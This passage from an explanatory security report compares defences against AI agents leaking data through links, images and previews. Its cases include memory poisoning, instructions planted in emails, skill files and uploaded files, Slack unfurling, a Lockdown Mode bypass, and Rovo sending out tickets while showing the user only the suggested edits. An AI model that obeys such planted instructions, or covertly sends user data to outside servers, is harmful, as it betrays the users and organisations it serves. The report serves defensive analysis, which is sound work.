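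The table compares the main sources of addresses. For ChatGPT, the source usually doesn't matter, because the software looks for the address in OpenAI's index.

| Where the address came from | ChatGPT | Claude's chat after the July correction | Claude's developer tools by default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's message | Allowed, as Rehberger understands it | Allowed | Allowed |
| A web search result | Allowed if in the index | Allowed | Allowed |
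| A link in a fetched page | Allowed if in the index | Blocked | Allowed |
| Only the model's own output | Allowed if in the index | Blocked | Blocked |

As the last row shows, ChatGPT can open a museum's page using an address it learned in training, as long as the crawler has recorded that address. Claude has to find the address through search first, even if the one it learned in training is correct. Claude's rule doesn't require Anthropic to maintain an index of the public web for this purpose, but it does require the software to keep an accurate record of where each address came from.

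That record can be hard to keep when an agent uses several tools. By default, the API version accepts addresses in the output of tools that the developer runs, even when the output repeats text that Claude wrote, such as an error message that quotes it. The software may then treat an address that Claude composed as coming from outside, unless the developer excludes such tools. The documentation describes how to do this.

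The API tool also rejects addresses that are longer than 250 characters or that seem to contain a password or access key, unless the user or developer supplied that credential. The credential check could catch an obvious leak, but it has the same weakness as other scanners for secrets. The tool also keeps copies of pages it has fetched, which resembles Rehberger's first proposal for ChatGPT, although Anthropic says the purpose is to improve performance and avoid redundant requests. Newer versions let developers bypass the copies when they need fresh information.

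Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) report that from 7 October, Managed Agents, its service for building and running agents, could fetch only addresses that had already appeared in the session. The service is stricter than the API about other tools, and doesn't count an address found only in an attached document or a command's output. But it still accepts links from fetched pages, which Anthropic had stopped Claude's chat from accepting in July.

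Rehberger had warned of a related problem at OpenAI, where a developer might build a new feature without knowing about the address check. A company can reduce that risk by sending every product's outgoing requests through the same checking service. Anthropic has added some central controls of this kind. Since 20 October, an organisation's administrators have been able to turn off web fetch in the API and Managed Agents, or restrict the domains it may contact. In Managed Agents, these restrictions also apply to redirects.

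## Leaving the decision to the user: warnings and Lockdown Mode

When ChatGPT is about to load an address that isn't in OpenAI's public index, it may warn the user that the link is unverified and ask what to do. Users can also choose a stricter setting in advance, Lockdown Mode, in which the software refuses risky requests without asking.

### ChatGPT's link warning

In a message titled "Check this link is safe", OpenAI warns users that the link is unverified and that opening it may share data from the conversation with another site. The message shows the address and lets users copy or open it. OpenAI advises users to avoid the link if something looks wrong, and to ask ChatGPT for a different source or a summary instead.

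The warning explains the danger clearly, but the user still has to judge whether this address contains private data. That would be easy with OpenAI's placeholder, but a model can make the same information look like the codes in ordinary addresses. Copying the link is no safer, because pasting the address into a browser sends the same request.

Many people struggle to read web addresses, even undisguised ones. *Falling for Phishing* (2021) cites an earlier study in which most people expected an address to lead to the organisation named in it, wherever the name appeared. To spot a leak, the user has to check what the address contains as well as whose site it leads to.

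More detailed warnings may not help. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), a paper on phishing emails, reports that adding information to a warning people can ignore doesn't improve their ability to detect phishing. Some designers have tried forcing a delay or an extra click, but people can get used to those too and stop paying attention.

OpenAI makes a similar argument against relying on a short list of trusted sites, saying that frequent false alarms teach users to click through warnings without thinking. The public index should cause fewer warnings because it covers many more addresses. But the argument also applies to OpenAI's own warning, since each harmless link that triggers it makes users less likely to read the next warning.

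### What 1,053 testers approved

For its August 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in a specially built environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

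The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Willison pointed out that auto mode would have let the other 11% through.

The study also suggests that a person would add little as a second layer. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the tester for each command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better if they reviewed only the few commands that the software couldn't confidently approve or block, but the study didn't test that.

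Fatigue seems to be part of the problem. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Even the early figure is low, which suggests shorter sessions alone would not make approval reliable.

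Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it paid for the study and published it to explain why auto mode was becoming Claude Code's default. The testers weren't risking their own files, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. Software that refused everything would score 100%, so interpreting the 89% requires knowing the share of harmless commands that auto mode blocks, which Anthropic doesn't give for this study.

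Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, although most of those are probably for safe commands. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own modes, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the users or their projects.

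### How far a command resembles a link or an image

A permission prompt for a command has the same basic weakness as the link warning, because the user sees technical text and has to work out what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions went through under automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files.

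Two other differences make it unsafe to apply the 13.6% figure to links, because both should make people more willing to refuse. Coding agents may ask for approval hundreds of times a day, while ChatGPT's link warning should appear much less often. Refusing a command may also stop the work, whereas a user who refuses a link can simply ask for another source.

But the commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous, and the people judging them were professional testers. A link that leaks data can look ordinary, and the person reading it may know nothing about web addresses. Images are even harder to judge, because a user can't tell whether a picture is worth loading without seeing it. Claude's 2023 "Show Image" button left that choice to users.

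*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners decide what to permit, recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone. A programmer can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can take back private data once a web request has delivered it.

People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that participants who decided on each action separately blocked about 60% of the actions that went too far. The prompts were few and written in everyday terms, and more than a third deserved a refusal. A ChatGPT user who has opened hundreds of harmless links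 has much less reason to suspect the next one.

Better wording might improve the link warning. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a review screen organised around consequences. People approved fewer unsafe actions with it than with a log of the same evidence, but the sample was too small to be sure the screen was the reason. ChatGPT's warning could highlight any words in the address that also appear in the conversation, which would help users notice readable data but not data that had been disguised.

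Clearer warnings can't fix every problem with approving one action at a time. The same paper points out that a series of acceptable actions can add up to something the user has forbidden. For example, if a model leaks data through its choice of public addresses, no single address will look wrong.

### Decisions made in advance

Deciding in advance avoids interruptions and lets people think about risk when they aren't in the middle of a task, but Yan found that it doesn't necessarily protect them better. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. This group blocked about 40% of the actions that went too far, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved every action and 14.5 points less than a group whose agent had an automated reviewer.

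The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the task. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time once writing time was included.

The agent in the study overreached without an attacker, and the three groups' systems differed in several ways. The result still suggests that an advance setting gives strong protection only if it settles the later decision. Lockdown Mode does this for the features it turns off. For example, users can normally approve network access for code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editor for documents and code, but not in Lockdown Mode.

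### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans. In June it began offering the setting to personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. The table is based on OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
| --- | --- |
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date |
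| Images | ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary answers or retrieve them from the web; uploading and generating images still work |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas | No network access, and the user can't approve any |
| Files from the web | ChatGPT can't download them for data analysis, but can use files the user uploads |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes to outside services where these conflict with the mode's protections |

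Stored pages provide stronger protection than the public-index rule, which still lets the operator of an outside server learn something from the address the model chooses. In Lockdown Mode, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), browsing sends no live requests outside the company's controlled network. An attacker running a server therefore can't see which page the model chose, provided OpenAI doesn't collect pages in response to individual users' requests. However, ChatGPT can't check today's train times or read a page that OpenAI hasn't stored.

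Lockdown Mode leaves the other two parts of the lethal trifecta in place. ChatGPT keeps its memory of the user, people can still upload private files, and planted instructions can still reach the model. The mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, so someone who turns it on for sensitive work in ChatGPT doesn't get the same protection in Codex.

In workplaces where administrators manage ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode's protection depends partly on their choices. The mode doesn't automatically turn off every connected app, and OpenAI asks administrators to enable only trusted apps and the actions that employees need. OpenAI also warns against letting ChatGPT write to even a trusted app unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. Administrators therefore make much the same decision as a developer choosing which servers to put on an allowlist.

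OpenAI says Lockdown Mode substantially reduces the risk of data theft but doesn't guarantee complete protection. It warns of "unforeseen combinations of capabilities", and the security company Check Point found a weakness of this kind. ChatGPT can display a working preview of web-page code inside a conversation. A sandbox should have prevented the preview from contacting outside servers without the user's consent, but the way it handled pop-up windows made it possible to bypass both the sandbox and Lockdown Mode.

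The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that a flaw in ChatGPT's desktop app let attackers steal chats without any action by the user. OpenAI fixed it on 18 September. Data could leave through a preview feature, so the attack didn't depend on persuading a model to break Lockdown Mode's rules. A fixed rule can reliably restrict browsing and still fail to protect the conversation if developers overlook another part of the product.

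### Who should bear the default risk?

Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode when it reached personal accounts. He liked that it uses deterministic rules to restrict how data can leave, instead of a model that an attacker might deceive. But he also took the arrival of a stricter mode as a sign that the default protection wasn't robust.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that Lockdown Mode was "not meant for everyone". He recommended it to people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle, and said the loss of features was worthwhile for them. When OpenAI announced the mode, it gave executives and security teams at prominent organisations as examples of such people and said most users did not need it.

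These positions are compatible. OpenAI says it turns some features off in Lockdown Mode because it can't provide "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety" for them. As Willison inferred, people who use those features in the default mode must be relying on weaker protection. That protection may still be enough for people whom skilled attackers are unlikely to target, which is the judgement behind Stuckey's advice.

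Stuckey's criteria work best for attacks aimed at a chosen person. An instruction planted on a public web page can affect anyone who asks an assistant to read that page, and ordinary users also discuss their health and finances with ChatGPT. To protect themselves, these users would have to know that prompt injection exists and find Lockdown Mode in their security settings. Willison objected to Notion's agent for a similar reason in 2025, because the company left decisions about risky connections to users who were "unlikely to understand the nature of the threat".

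Partly to inform people better, OpenAI introduced an "Elevated Risk" label alongside Lockdown Mode for certain features in ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser. A programmer who gives Codex network access, for example, sees the label and an explanation of the risks. OpenAI acknowledges that the industry hasn't fully solved the security problems of some of these features, but thinks users should be able to decide whether to use them. This is a better time to ask than when someone is about to open a link, because the programmer is already choosing how the tool should work. But they still have to judge a risk that OpenAI is better placed to measure.

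Turning on all of Lockdown Mode for everyone would probably not work either. Many people would lose features they want, and personal users can turn the mode off for a single chat. Claude Code's users have often accepted less protection to avoid interruptions. Anthropic reports that 62% have bypassed permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. People who switched Lockdown Mode off out of habit would gain little from having it on by default.

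OpenAI could instead set the default separately for each feature. Most users would hardly miss images from unverified addresses, so there is little reason to make them responsible for that risk. Turning off agent mode, however, removes the product that some users are paying for, and they may reasonably accept some risk to keep it. Those users may still not recognise a dangerous link, so OpenAI would need to protect them from requests they can't judge.

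## Outside the chat window: link previews, email and other apps

OpenAI's first protection against such requests, the url_safe check of December 2023, worked only on ChatGPT's web page, and every other client needed its own code to use it. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* reports that the macOS app, released in 2024, and the Android app both lacked that code and loaded outside images without any check.

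### ChatGPT's unprotected apps

By then, ChatGPT's new memory feature, which carries notes about the user from one conversation to the next, had made the gap more dangerous. Rehberger showed that a hostile web page could make ChatGPT save an attacker's instruction to memory. In all later chats in the macOS app, that instruction made ChatGPT send the attacker everything the user typed and every reply. Memory is tied to the user's account rather than to one client, so the check on ChatGPT's website probably didn't protect someone who later opened the same account in the macOS app.

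OpenAI fixed only one of the two parts of this attack. When Rehberger reported in May 2024 that web pages could plant false memories, OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June he sent a demonstration that included the image leak, and in September OpenAI changed the macOS app so that it no longer sent out data through images. After the fix, a web page could still make ChatGPT save a memory.

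Codex, another OpenAI app, had grown from a coding tool into a general assistant, and it had the same gap in 2026, after OpenAI had published its stricter public-index rule. According to PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*, a hostile email could make Codex put the user's other emails into an image address that submitted them to a Google form, as in the attack on Superhuman. ChatGPT's index rule would have held that request.

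PromptArmor reported the flaw on 21 April, and OpenAI had fixed it by the time PromptArmor published on 21 May. NVD's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026), a July record that OpenAI supplied, probably describes the same flaw. It states that the Codex app for macOS loaded outside images automatically, and it reports no known attacks.

Only OpenAI could have enforced the guarantee in these apps, because it ran the servers and wrote every client. The server-side check Rehberger recommended in 2023 would have protected each new app from launch.

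### Why a policy doesn't travel with the text

A CSP has a similar limit because it applies only to the web page that sets it. If software posts the answer in Slack, emails it or saves it in a log, the next program displays the text under its own rules.

PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* shows how this can leak data even after a control has blocked the output. PromptArmor built a mock tool that helped a bank check its customers' identities. A planted instruction made the tool's assistant write an image address containing a customer's data, but a second model flagged the answer and the tool never displayed it. OpenAI's platform, which supplied the model, kept the answer in a log. When the developer opened the log to investigate, OpenAI's log viewer rendered the Markdown and loaded the image, which sent the data to the server at that address.

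A CSP, a sanitizer or a plain-text display in the bank's tool would not have helped, because they affect only that tool's screen. A successful block could even lead a developer to the log. A sanitizer that removes an image may leave an odd, empty answer, and a thumbs-down from the user may prompt someone to review it.

The app's developers couldn't repair OpenAI's log viewer. PromptArmor reported the problem in November 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports for others, and Bugcrowd closed the report in December as "not applicable". After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI said it had not seen the original report. It confirmed the flaw, reopened the report on 22 January 2026 and said it was working on a fix. PromptArmor had also found the same behaviour in several screens where developers test their assistants.

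### Link previews in messaging programs

In an ordinary chat window, a link sends nothing until the user clicks it. Messaging programs such as Slack, Telegram and Discord often show a title and picture next to a link, which requires fetching the page first. Developers call this unfurling. Slack's *Unfurling links in messages* explains that the company's servers fetch every address in a message to find out what kind of content it leads to. By default, they do this for messages from apps as well as from people.

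If an agent posts OpenAI's placeholder link with private data filled in, Slack therefore delivers the data to the attacker without anyone clicking the link. Rehberger warned about this in August 2024 in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, on Embrace The Red. He posted a message with an ordinary link and found the request from Slack's preview service in his own server's log. Willison (2024), who had been following data leaks from chatbots since 2023, wrote that he hadn't thought of this one before.

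A CSP can't block a preview, because the request starts on Slack's server. An address check on the agent's browsing tool doesn't cover it either, since the agent writes the link but doesn't open it. The promise behind OpenAI's own check applies "when fetching resources", which leaves out a fetch by another company.

The developer of the app that posts the message can turn previews off. Slack accepts two settings with each message: `unfurl_links` for pages that are mostly text, and `unfurl_media` for images, video and audio. A developer has to set both to false to stop Slack from fetching the address. If only one is off, Slack would presumably still contact the server to find out what kind of content the link leads to, so data could leak even if no preview appeared. Slack now advises developers to consider disabling previews for messages written by a language model, but it leaves them on by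 default.

Readers have less control. Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* explains how to hide previews or remove one from a message, but Slack fetches the link when someone posts it, so hiding the preview probably comes too late to protect the data.

Some AI developers missed the problem even after Rehberger's warning. Anthropic wrote a connector that let agents post in Slack. It used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34072*, an agent using the connector could leak data through Slack's link previews. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3, lists every default installation as affected and credits Rehberger with finding it. Anthropic has deprecated the connector.

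### PromptArmor's tests of agents in messaging programs

In February 2026, PromptArmor invited the public to test other combinations of agents and messaging apps. Its test site recorded each preview request and the data sent with it. Participants could then say which agent had sent the link, or report that no preview had appeared.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, an agent that people run themselves and message like a contact, leaked data through Telegram with its default settings. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also names Slack, Discord, and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio agents. Participants chose what to test and identified the agents themselves, so the results show that certain combinations of app and agent were exposed, but not how common the problem was.

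An OpenClaw user can turn off Telegram previews by adding one line to the agent's configuration file. OpenClaw's developers could have turned them off by default, which would have protected users who had never heard of link previews.

PromptArmor thinks that messaging companies should offer a way to turn previews off, and that agent developers should use it or let their users choose. It would also like preview settings for individual chats, so that a company could create a channel that is safe for agents. Slack's two flags already let developers turn previews off, but they protect only the customers of developers who know about them.

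Slack could instead turn previews off for all apps unless a developer asks for them. An app that posts news articles would then lose its previews until its developer changed the code. That seems minor compared with a leaked password, though the change would also affect many apps that don't use a language model. Agent developers can turn previews off more selectively because they know which messages a model wrote.

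### Copilot Cowork: an email to its own user

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork can read a user's company files and act for them in Outlook (email) and Teams (messaging). According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork would ask permission before sending an email or posting in Teams. But in May 2026, PromptArmor reported in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork sent messages to its own user immediately, without asking permission, and that users had no setting to change this.

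The exception covers messages addressed only to the user, who already has access to everything Cowork can read, but these messages could still send data elsewhere. They could contain images hosted on outside servers. When the user opened a message, Outlook or Teams loaded the images, which sent data to those servers. Marketing emails had long used the same behaviour to track readers.

Cowork could also obtain download links that worked without a password for anyone who had them. An image address containing one of these links was enough to leak a whole file. Willison (2026) saw the incident as another example of what he considers the biggest challenge in designing agents, which is keeping attackers from using them to steal data.

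The planted instructions took up five lines of an 81-line "skill", a file that describes how the agent should do a task. The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. It leaked more files with Claude Opus 4.7 than with automatic model selection, because Opus searched more thoroughly for recent documents.

The user had little chance to intervene. Cowork's activity display showed that it had posted a message but not what the message contained, and opening a note from one's own assistant is normal. People can also schedule Cowork to repeat a task while they're away, including the kind of weekly review PromptArmor used in its demonstration.

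Administrators could reduce the damage by blocking downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites. This would stop Cowork from getting the download links, but employees could no longer print those files or open them in the Word and Excel apps. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) notes that Copilot could still read the documents. A planted instruction might therefore still put some of their text into an image address. The guide also recommends keeping approval prompts on for every email and Teams post, but this doesn't help with messages that never trigger a prompt.

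Microsoft was in the best position to prevent the leak because it made the agent, Cowork, and both programs that displayed the messages, Outlook and Teams. It could have required approval for every message, removed outside images from messages that Cowork wrote, or stopped Outlook and Teams from loading those images. Approval would probably have been the weakest option, since few people would refuse a recap they had just requested. Removing the images before sending would also have protected people who read Cowork's messages in another company's mail program.

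PromptArmor described the problem as a design risk in the product rather than a specific bug, and published it so that users would know what they were accepting. Its article records no response from Microsoft to the finding. PromptArmor reported a separate flaw in Cowork's sandbox on 24 June. Its *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* says Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated that flaw.

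### Atlassian Rovo: search was off, but the page opener wasn't

Atlassian makes Jira, which companies use to track work, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. Its assistant, Rovo, can read both, along with connected services such as Slack and Google Workspace. An administrator can turn off web search for the whole organisation and might reasonably expect this to stop Rovo from contacting outside websites.

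PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* found in August 2026 that Rovo could still leak data after a setting removed its search tool. The setting left the tool for opening pages, which Rovo could use to open addresses it had composed itself. In the demonstration, a user uploaded a file with hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo did so, but also sent tickets and documents to an outside server. When the user returned to the chat, it showed only the suggested changes to the tickets.

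The Hacker News (2026) points out that Atlassian describes the setting as a way to let users add public websites to Rovo's sources. Atlassian doesn't say on its page about the setting whether it also covers addresses that Rovo composes and opens on its own. Administrators who wanted to stop data from leaving were relying on a control that Atlassian had documented only as a way to choose what Rovo could read.

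PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May. Atlassian thanked the company and gave it a case number but, according to PromptArmor, did not reply to follow-ups in June and July. PromptArmor published its findings on 5 August and said the attack still worked. As of 8 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that the flaw had been fixed.

Atlassian had responded more fully to another report about Rovo. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a link that opened Rovo with an attacker's instructions already entered, much like the link in SearchLeak. One click made Rovo collect data the user could access and send it out. According to The Hacker News' summary of the Bugcrowd record, Atlassian fixed the flaw on its servers on 8 July and paid a $6,000 bounty. The person who reported the flaw confirmed the fix.

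PromptArmor said its own attack still worked four weeks later, so the July repair may only have stopped links from delivering instructions, though neither company's report confirms or rules this out. Such a repair would protect Rovo from RovoBlast but not from a hostile file. Checking the addresses Rovo opens could help with both.

Administrators can limit which apps and connected services Rovo may use. Varonis also advises turning off browsing agents that employees don't need. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports that companies can't remove Rovo completely, though The Hacker News says they can block its features in supported apps. If a site runs several apps from the Jira family, however, Rovo's chat stays available until an administrator blocks Rovo in all of them.

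An administrator can choose between the settings Atlassian provides but can't add a missing check to the page-opening tool. Atlassian could stop Rovo from opening addresses it has composed, as Anthropic does with Claude, or make the search setting remove both tools. Users had even less control, because Rovo didn't ask them before opening the address.

### Plain text, preview settings and removing links

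Showing an answer as plain text stops its images from loading, so it would have protected people using ChatGPT's macOS app or OpenAI's log viewer. It doesn't work in Slack, which recognised and fetched the address in Rehberger's test message even though the message was plain text. Google's fix for Vertex AI, which leaves addresses on the screen as text, would therefore fail if someone connected the same model to Slack without turning off link previews.

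**Preview settings** solve that problem with little inconvenience to the reader, who can still click the link. But each messaging program has its own settings, and developers have to set them correctly in every connector they write. The settings also apply only to the original message. If a colleague pastes the link into another Slack channel, Slack's default applies again.

**Removing links before the message leaves the agent** protects readers whatever program they use, even if someone forwards the message. The filter has to recognise anything those programs might treat as an address, which is harder than matching a single renderer. Removing every link would also make a research agent much less useful, since its readers need the sources. A rule like Google's link grounding would remove only the addresses that the model composed, though the model's choice among the remaining links could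 still leak a little information.

| Where the data left | Plain text | Preview settings | Removing composed addresses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT's macOS app | Stops it | Not relevant | Stops it |
| OpenAI's log viewer | Stops it if the viewer uses it | Not relevant | Stops it only if the log stores the cleaned answer |
| An agent's message in Slack or Telegram | Doesn't stop it | Stops it until someone reposts the link | Stops it |
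| Copilot Cowork's message to its user | Stops the images | Doesn't stop the images | Stops it if the filter covers images |
| Rovo's page-opening tool | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it unless the tool applies the same rule |

For an agent that posts in messaging apps, filtering out composed addresses and turning off previews work well together. With previews off, the app does not automatically open an address that the filter missed, and the filter still protects a message that someone copies elsewhere. Neither control would have helped with Rovo, which opened the attacker's address before it finished its answer.
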